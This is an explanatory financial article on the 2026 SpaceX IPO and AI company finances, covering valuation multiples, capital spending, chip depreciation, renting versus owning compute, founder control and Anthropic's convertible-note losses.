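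Ritter told Charles Schwab that IPOs valued at more than 10 times sales have done worse on average than those valued at lower multiples, a broader finding based on more companies. SpaceX would still be far above that multiple if its revenue quadrupled and its valuation stayed the same.

Revenue growth can justify a high price-to-sales ratio. Suppose an investor wants SpaceX to return 10% a year for five years, and that it then trades at 24 times sales, like Nvidia in the Reuters comparison. SpaceX would have to be worth $2.85 trillion and have revenue of about $119 billion, so its revenue would have to grow by 45% a year. If revenue reached even the $330 billion that Morgan Stanley projected, the offer price would look cheap. But if revenue grew by 30% a year, which is very fast for a company of its size, it would be about $69 billion after five years. At 24 times sales, SpaceX would be worth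 $1.67 trillion, slightly less than at the offer price.

### A market of $28.5 trillion

Witheiler's second condition was an "absolutely unbounded" market. Some evidence suggests that growing markets help. In a sample of 7,434 IPOs from 1982 to 2006, those in fast-growing industries did much better over two years than those in slow-growing ones, leaving aside the bubble years. The difference was larger for big companies.

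SpaceX's prospectus estimates the company's total addressable market, the amount all possible customers could spend on products like its own, at $28.5 trillion. That is about a quarter of the world's annual economic output. Almost all of that estimate is for AI, where SpaceX had the least revenue.

| Business | 2025 revenue | Share of revenue | Claimed market | Share of claimed market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
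| Rockets and other space work | $4.1 billion | 22% | $0.4 trillion | 1% |
| Starlink | $11.4 billion | 61% | $1.6 trillion | 6% |
| AI | $3.2 billion | 17% | $26.5 trillion | 93% |

A market this large makes almost any forecast look modest. Goldman Sachs's forecast of $474 billion in revenue for 2030 is less than 2% of it, but reaching that figure would require revenue to grow 25-fold in five years. An investor can always shrink the required share by defining the market more broadly. A huge market also attracts competitors, who may take most of the sales or force prices down.

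Aswath Damodaran, a New York University finance professor known for his work on valuation, valued SpaceX's rocket, Starlink and AI businesses separately. His main objection concerned xAI, which he thought was losing too much money to plausibly win a significant share of a $26 trillion AI market. The consulting firm Cape Fear Advisors made a similar point, putting xAI's annualized revenue at about $500 million, compared with $30 billion for Anthropic and $25 billion for OpenAI. The rest of the AI segment's revenue presumably comes mostly from the social network X, which xAI bought in 2025.

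Supporters replied that the Anthropic and Google contracts had proved the value of xAI's position. The contracts do show that xAI can build data centers that leading AI developers will pay for, but not that customers want xAI's own models. xAI rented all of Colossus 1 to a competitor, which suggests that it had less use for the data center itself. The short seller Jim Chanos argued that xAI was turning into a supplier of rented computing, a commodity business that investors usually value much less than a leading AI developer.

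Supporters also make a stronger argument, that Starlink gives SpaceX a solid commercial base. Starlink was SpaceX's only profitable segment, and it was expected to grow from 10 million subscribers to almost 17 million during 2026. But if Starlink were valued at 24 times its 2025 revenue, the same ratio as Nvidia, it would be worth about $274 billion, or 15% of SpaceX's value at the offer price.

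## How does heavy capital spending change what revenue is worth?

Heavy capital spending makes each dollar of revenue worth less to shareholders, because more of it has to pay for chips and data centers. Profit reflects this spending only gradually, since accounting rules spread the cost of equipment over the years a company expects to use it. In the third quarter of 2026, SpaceX reported an operating profit of $2.8 billion, although its capital spending exceeded its revenue by $5 billion.

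### From a dollar of revenue to free cash flow

The table follows one dollar of revenue at an imaginary AI developer that owns its data centers. It leaves out interest and taxes.

| Step | Amount | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | – | $1.00 |
| Serving users (electricity, staff, partners' fees) | −$0.30 | $0.70 |
| Training new models (researchers, electricity) | −$0.20 | $0.50 |
| Sales and administration | −$0.10 | $0.40 (EBITDA) |
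| Depreciation of chips and buildings | −$0.30 | $0.10 (operating profit) |
| Depreciation added back, because it uses no cash | +$0.30 | $0.40 |
| New chips and buildings | −$1.20 | −$0.80 (free cash flow) |

EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization) ignores the cost of equipment. Operating profit subtracts a share of what the company paid for equipment in earlier years. Free cash flow is the cash from operations minus all of this year's capital spending. So the same dollar of revenue gives 40 cents of EBITDA, 10 cents of operating profit and a cash shortfall of 80 cents.

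SpaceX's actual results for 2025 were worse on the first two measures and slightly better on the third. For every dollar of revenue, it had 22 cents of EBITDA, an operating loss of 14 cents and free cash flow of −75 cents, according to *Space Exploration Technologies Corp (SPCX)*. Its free cash flow fell from slightly positive in 2023 to −$5.4 billion in 2024 and −$14.0 billion in 2025.

Negative free cash flow is not always a bad sign, since new chips should bring in revenue later. But shareholders or lenders have to cover the shortfall until then, and they profit only if the chips earn more than they cost before becoming obsolete.

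Training costs raise a similar question. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in 2025 that a developer can lose money every year even if each of its models is profitable. In his example, a model costs $100 million to train and earns $200 million the next year, but by then the company is spending $1 billion on its successor. This is a fair point about a growing company, but it would reassure investors more if a developer could stop training new models and keep its customers. It probably can't, because several competitors are releasing better models every few months.

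### How long do chips last?

Suppose a company buys $100 billion of chips. It records $20 billion of depreciation a year if it expects them to last five years, or $33 billion if it expects them to last three. With revenue of $60 billion a year and other costs of $30 billion, it reports an annual profit of $10 billion in the first case and a loss of $3 billion in the second, although its customers, chips and cash are the same.

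The mistake eventually shows up in the accounts. If the company assumes its chips will last five years but they are worthless after three, it will have reported $30 billion of profit by then and still have $40 billion of chips on its books. It has to write those off, turning the three-year profit into a $10 billion loss.

Large technology companies disagree about how long servers stay useful. In early 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half. The investor Michael Burry has argued that two or three years is more realistic for AI chips and that longer depreciation schedules inflate profits.

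SpaceX's contracts are evidence for a longer chip life, at least during a shortage. Colossus 1 began operating in 2024, and two years later Anthropic agreed to pay about $68,000 a year for each chip there. That is probably more than most of the chips cost new, though the price also covers the building, power and networking. But rents could fall quickly if supply caught up with demand, and then old chips might not earn enough to pay for their electricity.

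### Owning and renting

A developer that rents its computing needs the same chips, but the cost appears elsewhere in its accounts. The next table compares two companies, each with $60 billion of revenue and $30 billion of other costs. One buys the $100 billion of chips and uses them for five years, while the other rents identical chips for $26 billion a year.

| | Owner | Renter |
|---|---|---|
| EBITDA each year | $30 billion | $4 billion |
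| Operating profit each year | $10 billion | $4 billion |
| Free cash flow, first year | −$70 billion | $4 billion |
| Free cash flow, each later year | $30 billion | $4 billion |
| Free cash flow over five years | $50 billion | $20 billion |

The owner looks much better on EBITDA and much worse on first-year cash flow, so comparing it with a renter on either measure alone is misleading. Over five years the owner ends up $30 billion ahead, which is what the company renting out the chips earns for tying up $100 billion and risking that nobody wants them. Some long leases count as purchases under accounting rules, so a renter's accounts can partly resemble an owner's.

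Renting computing capacity is safer than owning it only if the renter can stop. Anthropic has been renting some of its capacity on short contracts, described in its prospectus as costing "significantly more" than its multi-year deals, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. To replace that expensive capacity, it has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated computing payments (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026). These commitments will give Anthropic cheaper computing, but they also expose it to much of the risk of owning the capacity.

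That burden depends almost entirely on revenue growth. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue equals an annual rate of $68 billion. If the $895 billion were due over ten years and revenue stayed at that rate, the commitments would exceed Anthropic's revenue for the decade. If revenue grew 10% a year, they would take about 75% of it, and if it grew 28% a year, about 27%.

### SpaceX's AI business

SpaceX is an owner, and its AI segment shows how differently the measures can move. The table's third-quarter operating profit is an estimate, explained below.

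| | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.2 billion | $0.8 billion | $2.6 billion | $7.6 billion |
| Adjusted EBITDA | −$1.2 billion | −$0.6 billion | $1.2 billion | – |
| Operating profit | −$6.4 billion | −$2.5 billion | −$1.3 billion | $0.4 billion to $1 billion |
| Capital spending | $12.7 billion | $7.7 billion | $15.8 billion | $16.4 billion |
| Capital spending per dollar of revenue | $3.97 | $9.44 | $6.17 | $2.18 |

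Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing* gives the losses for 2025 and early 2026, and the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz gives the capital spending for 2025. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in the second quarter the segment had adjusted EBITDA of $1.15 billion but lost $1.26 billion. The gap of $2.4 billion, probably mostly depreciation and share-based pay, was almost as large as the segment's revenue. An investor who looked only at EBITDA would have thought the business had turned profitable.

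The AI segment probably did turn profitable a quarter later. SpaceX earned $2.79 billion from operations that quarter, of which $2.37 billion came from its connectivity business, mostly Starlink, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). That leaves $0.4 billion for rockets and AI together. The rocket business lost about $0.6 billion in the second quarter. If it lost the same amount again, the AI segment earned about $1 billion.

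That profit depends heavily on how long the equipment lasts. SpaceX spent about $53 billion on its AI business from the start of 2025 to September 2026. If all of that had gone to chips, depreciation would be $2.6 billion a quarter over five years and $4.4 billion over three. The difference is larger than the segment's estimated profit. The true difference is smaller because buildings and power equipment last longer than chips, but some of the new equipment was probably not yet in use in September and so had not begun to depreciate.

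Spending is also still accelerating. *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026) reports that SpaceX's finance chief expects capital spending of $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter, up from $19.6 billion in the third. That would bring the year's total to between $83 billion and $88 billion, about as much as the IPO raised. Analysts raised their forecasts for the year from $48.7 billion before the second-quarter results, according to Fortune (2026), to about $70 billion by October, still below that total.

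Whether this spending pays off depends on who pays for the computing. The analyst Craig Moffett argues that the AI boom ultimately needs customers outside the technology industry. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) notes that SpaceX didn't disclose in its filing how much of its AI revenue comes from such customers. The research firm Gartner estimates that data center owners need $8.5 trillion through 2030 but that AI-linked revenue will be at most $3.6 trillion. If that is roughly right, some owners will lose a lot of money, although those with the cheapest power and the best customers may not.

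### Anthropic and OpenAI in the same quarter

Anthropic and OpenAI both rent much of their computing, so more of its cost appears in their operating results right away.

| Third quarter of 2026 | SpaceX | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $14.6 billion | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Growth from the previous quarter | 87% | 47% | almost 50% |
| Operating profit | $2.8 billion | −$0.6 billion | – |
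| Adjusted operating profit | – | about $2.5 billion | −$10.9 billion |
| Extra operating cost per extra dollar of revenue | $0.57 | $1.29 | $1.24 (adjusted) |

Anthropic's operating loss was $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. The company blamed expensive short-term computing and $2 billion of charges for matching its employees' donations. Excluding those charges and stock-based pay, it made about 15 cents on each dollar of revenue, down from 19 cents. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters.

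OpenAI lost $1.09 for each dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 in the second quarter, according to margins in Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Its total loss still grew by $0.8 billion, because each extra dollar of revenue came with $1.24 of extra costs. That 24-cent loss was smaller than the company's existing average loss per dollar, so the average fell. OpenAI will not break even by growing while each extra dollar of revenue adds more than a dollar of costs.

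The adjusted loss also excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, as the Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including it brings the loss to at least $13.5 billion, or $1.35 per dollar of revenue. Earlier forecasts look much too low. Advisor Perspectives cited a projected loss of around $14 billion for all of 2026, but OpenAI's adjusted operating losses for the second and third quarters alone total $21 billion.

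Anthropic reports sales through cloud partners gross, while OpenAI reports some of them net. This affects how their revenue compares but can't explain the gap in their profits.

SpaceX's 57 cents looks far better than the other two figures partly because SpaceX owns its assets rather than renting them. Its costs include only a little depreciation on that quarter's purchases, while a renter's costs include the full rent. Some of SpaceX's new revenue also came from buying Cursor, an AI coding company, rather than from growth in its existing business.

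### Working backwards from the price

An investor can also work out the growth that a share price requires from profits rather than from a price-to-sales ratio. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion pays no dividends and is to return 10% a year for ten years. It must then be worth:

$1.5 trillion × 1.10¹⁰ = $3.9 trillion

If investors at that point pay 25 times earnings, the company needs earnings of about $156 billion. At a net profit margin of 20%, that requires revenue of about $780 billion. Revenue would have to grow by about 28% a year from $68 billion to reach that level.

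These numbers are close to Anthropic's. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reported that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion and that OpenAI was raising money at $1.25 trillion. By the same calculation, OpenAI would need to grow about 29% a year from its $50 billion run rate, and SpaceX would need to grow about 32% a year at its early December price.

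The margin matters a great deal, and so does the number of shares, because each investor's stake shrinks when the company issues more. If the number of shares grows by 3% a year, the company has to be worth $5.2 trillion for each share to return 10% a year, compared with $3.9 trillion if the number stays constant.

| Net profit margin | Revenue needed | Growth needed per year | Growth needed with 3% more shares a year |
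|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,560 billion | 37% | 41% |
| 15% | $1,040 billion | 31% | 35% |
| 20% | $780 billion | 28% | 31% |
| 30% | $520 billion | 23% | 26% |
| 40% | $390 billion | 19% | 23% |

New shares dilute existing shareholders, but the company gets something in return. SpaceX issued about 3.4% more shares to buy Cursor for $60 billion, and Cursor's sales now add to its growth. But an investor has to look at revenue per share to see whether such a deal was worth it.

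Judging by past companies, this growth would be exceptional but perhaps not impossible. Amazon's revenue was $74 billion in 2013 and grew about 23% a year over the next ten years. Revenue at Alphabet, Google's parent, grew about 18% a year after reaching $66 billion in 2014, and Apple's grew about 15% a year after reaching $65 billion in 2010. Amazon's growth would have been enough at a 30% margin, but its margin in 2023 was about 5%.

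But none of these companies was growing nearly as fast as Anthropic, whose quarterly revenue was 12 times what it had been a year earlier. If its revenue doubled in the first year, it would need to grow only 21% a year for the other nine. The 20% margin may be the harder assumption to meet, since a company that has to keep buying computing and cutting prices might never reach it. The multiple of 25 is also generous for a company that spends most of its reported earnings on new chips.

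### Why valuations of SpaceX differ so much

Damodaran valued SpaceX at about $1.3 trillion, between Morningstar's $780 billion and the $1.77 trillion at the offer price. Most of the disagreement is about AI. Morningstar's analysts doubted xAI even more than Damodaran did. They thought it had no clear competitive advantage and might destroy value, because SpaceX could spend heavily on it and earn little back.

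Morningstar's most optimistic case valued SpaceX at $1.97 trillion, 11% above the offer price. It required fully reusable Starship rockets and commercially successful data centers in orbit, and the analysts gave it a 7% chance. By their estimate, a buyer at $135 was already paying about 90% of what SpaceX would be worth if both succeeded.

Long-range revenue forecasts differ even more. For 2040, PitchBook (2026), a data company, expected revenue of $150 billion, while Morgan Stanley expected $3.4 trillion, about 23 times as much. PitchBook estimated SpaceX's 2025 revenue at nearly $16 billion, close to the actual figure without AI, so its forecast probably leaves AI out. If so, nearly all of the difference comes from AI, which made up 17% of SpaceX's revenue in 2025. Musk said SpaceX would reach $1 trillion of revenue by 2030, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn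 in revenue by 2030*. That is higher than either bank's forecast for that year and more than twice Goldman Sachs's.

Even the underwriters' forecasts for 2030 don't justify the offer price on ordinary assumptions. Morgan Stanley's forecast of $330 billion in revenue would make the shares look cheap at Nvidia's 24 times sales, but Nvidia keeps more than half of its revenue as profit. A company with a 20% profit margin that trades at 25 times earnings is worth five times sales. At that multiple, SpaceX would be worth $1.65 trillion in 2030, or about $1.1 trillion in mid-2026 to an investor who wants 10% a year. Goldman Sachs's revenue forecast of $474 billion gives a mid-2026 value of about $1.5 trillion. The offer price makes sense only if margins are much higher or if very fast growth continues well into the 2030s. Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2040 assumes such growth, at 26% a year for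 the ten years after 2030.

Damodaran and Morningstar made their estimates before the AI segment's revenue rose sharply, and some of their doubts now look too strong. SpaceX's AI revenue in the third quarter was more than twice its total for all of 2025. But much of the increase came from renting out computing, which supports higher revenue estimates more clearly than higher margin estimates.

### Do heavy investors earn lower returns?

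On average, companies that sharply increase their capital spending have had lower share returns afterwards. Sheridan Titman, John Wei and Feixue Xie published the best-known study of this in 2004. They compared each US company's capital spending, as a fraction of its sales, with its own average over the previous three years. From 1973 to 1996, the fifth of companies with the largest increases later trailed the fifth with the smallest by about 2% a year in share returns, after adjustment for size and other characteristics.

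They suspected that managers were building empires and that investors were slow to notice. The effect was stronger at companies with plenty of cash and little debt, where managers have more freedom to spend. It disappeared in the 1980s, when managers who wasted money risked a hostile takeover. These findings are worrying for SpaceX, which had about $100 billion in cash after its IPO and which nobody can take over without Musk's consent. Its capital spending rose from 111% of revenue in 2025 to about 177% in the first nine months of 2026.

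Low returns could also follow heavy investment even if managers spent wisely and every share was fairly priced. When investors are willing to accept low returns, companies can raise money cheaply, so more projects are worth doing. Under either explanation, someone buying the shares can expect low returns.

The low returns of companies that invest heavily may also explain part of the poor record of new listings, since companies usually go public to raise money and then spend it. Evgeny Lyandres, Le Sun and Lu Zhang found in 2008 that adjusting for this effect removed about 80% of the IPO underperformance in their data.

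The evidence is weaker for very large companies. Michael Cooper, Huseyin Gulen and Michael Schill found in 2008 that companies with the fastest growth in total assets did much worse than those with the slowest, including among large companies. But in the same year, Eugene Fama and Kenneth French found the pattern only among small companies. A shortfall of 2% a year is also tiny compared with the range of possible outcomes for a single company like SpaceX.

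Amazon is the usual counterexample. It lost money every year until 2003 while it built warehouses and technology, and early shareholders who held on earned very large returns. During the pandemic, it roughly doubled its warehouse network, and its free cash flow fell to about −$12 billion in 2022. The shares lost half their value that year but gained about 80% the next, when spending slowed and free cash flow recovered.

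Amazon never spent as large a share of its sales on capital projects as the AI companies do. In 1999, its heaviest early year, its capital spending was about 17% of sales, and in 2021 it was about 13%. Customers also paid Amazon weeks before it had to pay its suppliers, which helped fund its growth. Even so, Amazon was a poor investment at the wrong price. Its shares fell by more than 90% between late 1999 and 2001, and someone who bought at the peak waited about ten years to break even.

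### Which figures to read next to revenue

For a company that owns its data centers, the most useful figures to add are free cash flow and the number of years over which it depreciates its chips. Free cash flow can make a growing company look worse than it is, so it helps to estimate how much cash would be left if the company only replaced equipment as it wore out, using depreciation as a rough guide to the replacement cost. In 2025 SpaceX's operations brought in about $6.7 billion of cash and its depreciation was also about $6.7 billion, so it would have roughly broken even on cash if it hadn't expanded.

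For a company that rents, the more informative figures are operating profit after stock-based compensation and future commitments, listed by the year they fall due. A total like $895 billion means little without that yearly breakdown.

Analysts expect SpaceX's capital spending to reach $197 billion in 2028 and its debt to reach $350 billion in 2029. At an interest rate of 5%, that debt would cost $17.5 billion a year, almost as much as SpaceX's revenue in 2025, and lenders get paid before shareholders.

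## What does the prospectus reveal that headlines miss?

A prospectus shows how little say new shareholders will have, which insiders do business with the company, and how many more shares it has already promised. Headlines rarely cover these points, and press reports got some basic facts about SpaceX and Anthropic wrong. Reading the prospectus is unlikely to turn up a bargain, because professional investors read it too, but it can show an investor which risks come with the shares.

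### A useful reading order

SpaceX's prospectus runs to more than 250 pages before the financial statements, and it opens with the company's case for itself. An investor can learn more by starting with who controls the company. The table also starts there, and it mostly uses the amended version SpaceX filed on June 3.

| Part | Question it answers | Answer for SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Share structure | Who can outvote me? | Elon Musk, with 82.4% of the votes |
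| Use of proceeds | Where will my money go? | AI computing, rockets and satellites, with no amount for each |
| Results by segment | Which business makes money? | Only Starlink |
| Cash flow | Can the company pay for its own growth? | No, free cash flow was −$14.0 billion in 2025 |
| Commitments | What has it already promised to pay? | Among other things, $10 billion if it decided not to buy Cursor |
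| Risk factors | What could go wrong? | Above all, delays to the Starship rocket |
| Related parties | Which insiders does it pay? | A director's firm, Tesla and others |
| Executive pay | What do managers earn rewards for? | Market value, a Mars colony and EBITDA, among other goals |
| Future share sales | How many more shares could reach the market? | About 1.35 billion new ones, besides those under lock-up |

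The share count in the prospectus summary leaves out the 1.35 billion new shares, so they are easy to miss. SpaceX had agreed to pay the satellite company EchoStar 262 million shares for radio spectrum, and buying Cursor would take about 444 million more at the offer price. Together, the two deals would add more shares than the 556 million in the main offering. Employees' options and stock awards account for the rest. In total, the number of shares could grow by about 10%.

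Lawyers list every danger they can think of in the risk factors section, since an omission could lead to a lawsuit, so the presence of a risk there means little. Passages that qualify the company's own pitch are more useful. SpaceX presents chip making and data centers in orbit as sources of growth, but warns that some of its plans depend on "technologies that do not exist" and may never be commercially viable.

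The financial summary also needs careful reading. SpaceX restated its past results to include xAI and the social network X, so its 2025 revenue includes businesses it bought only in 2026. Fortune (2026) noted that the company emphasized adjusted EBITDA of $6.6 billion for 2025, when it had an operating loss of $2.6 billion.

According to the prospectus, Anthropic's $15 billion-a-year computing contract covers about 325,000 chips at two data centers, so the rent is about $46,000 a year per chip. News reports described the contract as covering the 220,000 chips at Colossus 1, which would make the rent about $68,000 per chip.

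### How much control does Musk have?

The public bought Class A shares, which have one vote each. Class B shares have ten, and Musk held almost 92% of them. After the offering he had about 46% of all SpaceX's shares but 82.4% of the votes. Having more than half of the votes let him declare SpaceX a "controlled company", which is exempt from some rules on independent directors. Fortune (2026) wrongly reported that he could do this because he owned more than half of the shares.

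Musk's control goes beyond that 82.4%. Class B holders alone elect five of the eight directors, and only they can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman. In a letter that Fortune quoted, the overseers of several funds objected that "as a mathematical matter" he would have to vote against himself to lose his job.

Other shareholders can do little to pressure Musk. To submit most kinds of proposal, they must have held 3% of the shares or $1 million worth for six months, and they must seek support from holders of at least 67% of the votes. Shareholders other than Musk have less than 18% of the votes combined, so they can't meet the second requirement without asking him for support.

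Shareholders also give up jury trials, and they cannot bring a class action unless SpaceX agrees. Under the June 3 version, disputes go to a Texas business court. Mandatory arbitration, which Fortune focused on, applies only if another court makes a final decision not to transfer a case there. Losing the right to a class action probably matters more to a small investor, because someone who has lost $500 is unlikely to hire a lawyer alone.

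### The Mars award

In January 2026 SpaceX's board granted Musk 1 billion Class B shares. He earns them in 15 equal parts as the company's market value rises from $500 billion to $7.5 trillion, but only if SpaceX establishes a permanent Mars colony of at least a million people. The offer price already put SpaceX past the first three market-value targets, so the colony is the main obstacle.

Gerut is right on the most important point. Musk already has the shares and can vote them now, although he may never earn the right to sell them. But her article's $1 trillion value for the award is too high. If SpaceX reached a market value of $7.5 trillion with the number of shares unchanged, each share would be worth about $574, and the award about $574 billion. SpaceX would have to be worth about $13 trillion for the award to be worth $1 trillion.

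Gerut also writes that SpaceX "doesn't think he'll ever do it" and has set nothing aside. This probably refers to an accounting rule under which a company records the cost of such an award only once it considers the goal probable, and "not probable" is weaker than "never". SpaceX also doesn't need to set money aside for the award, because it pays in shares.

A second award to Musk has attracted less attention. He holds another 302 million Class B shares that he earns if SpaceX reaches certain market values and builds data centers away from Earth that deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. The prospectus states a goal of 100 gigawatts a year for orbital computing, a thousandth of that. The award replaced one from xAI, under which Musk had already earned 25 million Class A shares. He gave those up for an award that is much harder to earn but came with about 3 billion votes immediately.

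These extra votes make little difference for now, because Musk would still have 78% of the votes without the 1.3 billion unearned shares. They would matter much more if he sold other shares, because a Class B share becomes a Class A share when he sells it to an outsider. If he sold every share he has earned and the other Class B holders kept theirs, his unearned shares would make up about 73% of the remaining Class B. He could still choose most of the board and block his own removal, even though he would have no shares he could sell.

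SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, had 4 million stock options that depended on free cash flow above $2 billion. In January, just after a year in which free cash flow was −$14 billion, the board changed the condition to adjusted EBITDA, which excludes capital spending and depreciation. The award therefore no longer gives Johnsen a reason to limit investment. There may be a good reason for the change, since a cash flow target could discourage investment that SpaceX needs.

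### Deals with insiders

The section on related parties covers business with directors, executives and large shareholders. Much of it is minor, such as shared aircraft and $4 million for Musk's security in 2025. The exception is the computing equipment that xAI subsidiaries lease from Valor, an investment firm founded by Antonio Gracias, a SpaceX director. The three leases require $20.2 billion in payments over their lifetimes, more than SpaceX's revenue in 2025.

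SpaceX planned to put Gracias on the committee that sets executive pay and nominates directors. The board does not count him as independent, but a controlled company may appoint him anyway. Gracias and his funds also held about 503 million SpaceX shares, worth $68 billion at the offer price, so he has a strong interest in the share price as well as in the rent. Outside shareholders have little power to object if the leases are a bad deal, though the filing does not prove that they are.

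Another director, Donald Harrison, is a Google executive. The board judged him independent partly because business between the companies had not exceeded 5% of revenue in any of the past three years. Two days after the June 3 filing, Google signed its computing contract with SpaceX, worth about $11 billion a year at the full rate, or 59% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue.

### Do shareholders lose when founders keep control?

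Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel, two law professors, argue that SpaceX's share structure gives Musk "substantial value at the expense of public investors". They also study people who control a company while owning only a small part of it. Suppose someone who owns 10% can push through a deal that costs the company $500 million but is worth $100 million to them personally. They lose $50 million as a shareholder but still come out $50 million ahead. With a 40% stake, they would lose $200 million as a shareholder, more than they gain from the deal, so they would have no reason to do it.

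Musk owned about 40% of SpaceX, not counting shares he had yet to earn, so his interests are fairly close to those of other shareholders. The criticism applies more to the future, because he could sell most of his stake and still keep control.

Supporters of founder control argue that it protects projects that take years to pay off. Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani made this case carefully in 2016, arguing that a founder may see value in an idea they cannot prove to investors, and that control lets them pursue it without being fired after a bad year. Reusable rockets and Starlink are good examples of such ideas. But SpaceX developed both as a private company, whose large investors could negotiate terms before investing. Someone who buys shares on Nasdaq has to accept the existing terms, though they can sell whenever they like.

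Past returns don't suggest that investors should avoid dual-class shares. Ritter's February 2026 figures cover listings from 1980 to 2024 and measure returns from the first day's closing price.

| Type of company | Number of IPOs | Three-year return | Market-adjusted return | Style-adjusted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 42.7% | +13.8 points | +18.6 points |
| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −15.4 points | −2.4 points |
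| Other, dual-class | 615 | 22.9% | −17.1 points | −12.1 points |
| Other, single-class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −25.8 points | −13.8 points |
| All dual-class | 924 | 29.5% | −6.7 points | −1.9 points |
| All single-class | 8,329 | 18.0% | −22.0 points | −9.7 points |

Dual-class technology companies did much better than single-class ones, and the difference remains after Ritter's adjustment for company size and book value. Timing doesn't obviously explain it. About 20% of the single-class companies listed in the disastrous years 1999 and 2000, compared with 13% of the dual-class ones. But 18% of the dual-class companies listed in 2021, another very bad year, compared with 2% of the single-class ones.

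This does not show that founder control raises returns. Founders can insist on keeping control when investors are eager to own the company, so the most promising businesses may be the ones that list with dual-class shares. A few big winners can also noticeably raise the average of a group of only 309. One company that gained 2,000% would add more than 6 percentage points.

Three years may also be too short to judge. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that dual-class companies tend to start with higher valuations than similar single-class companies, but that the advantage fades within about six to nine years. Control may be most useful while a founder's original idea is still driving growth, but SpaceX was already 24 years old when it listed.

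### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic's structure is more unusual than SpaceX's. The cover page of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before the listing, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners | Almost none | Yes |
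| E | Employees other than the co-founders | On certain matters only | No |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a company | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the board | No |

Public shareholders therefore cannot win a vote that the founders oppose. The trust chooses most of the directors, and the founders hold a majority of the votes for the rest.

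Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Under Delaware law, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. If the board delayed a profitable model over safety concerns, shareholders would struggle to argue that it had failed in its duty. Only shareholders can sue over how the board balances these interests, and at a listed company they need to hold about $2 million of shares.

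The trust is meant to hold the company to that purpose. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) calls it the company's main innovation. Anthropic's announcement of the details described five trustees who had no financial interest in the company and whose power to choose directors would grow over time.

That independence has a drawback for investors. Musk loses billions of dollars when SpaceX's shares fall, but the trustees who choose most of Anthropic's board have no money of their own at stake. This also makes them less likely to put profit before safety.

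In practice the founders may matter more than the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it will run the company only once enough founders have left. He also thinks the trust looks more like an ordinary governance body than one focused on AI safety. This might reassure investors who worry that safety will reduce profits, but perhaps not those who bought the shares because of Anthropic's mission.

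### How Anthropic lost $104 billion without spending it

Net loss was the most misleading number in the coverage of Anthropic's filings. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) put the first-half loss of $80.7 billion in the headline. By the end of September, the loss had reached $104 billion. The table, based partly on reports collected in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026), shows that little of that loss came from running the business.

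| 2026 | First half | Third quarter | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.3 billion | $17.0 billion | $33.2 billion |
| Operating loss | $0.7 billion | $0.6 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Net loss | $80.7 billion | $23.3 billion | $104.0 billion |

Most of the difference comes from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. For example, a company might borrow $100 and let the lender convert the loan into ten shares, then worth $10 each. If the shares rise to $50, the lender's claim is worth $500. If the company carries the note at its current value, it must now report a debt of $500 and record the $400 increase as a loss, even though no cash has left the company. When the lender converts, the company hands over ten shares and the debt disappears.

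Anthropic's loss was so large because its valuation rose so much. If its valuation had fallen, the same accounting would have produced a gain. The adjustment for the first half was $72.4 billion. Subtracting that and the operating loss from the headline figure leaves about $7.6 billion of other costs, which is large but far below the headline figure.

Anthropic's operating loss was about 4 cents per dollar of revenue, not the $3.13 loss that a reader might infer from the headline. SpaceX's operating loss in 2025 was 14 cents per dollar of revenue, though its net loss of only $4.9 billion might make it seem in much better shape than Anthropic. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half and still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

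The headline of ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) is accurate but omits that the quarter's net loss was about 41 times its operating loss. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, attributes much of the $104 billion loss to a "one-off charge". That isn't quite right, because the company's convertible notes added to the loss in both the first half and the third quarter. The charges stop once the notes become shares.

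The charge reflects a real cost to earlier shareholders, who are left with a smaller part of the company because lenders are getting shares for far less than they are now worth. A new investor can account for this by using the number of shares after conversion to calculate the company's price. Subtracting the $104 billion as well would count the same cost twice.

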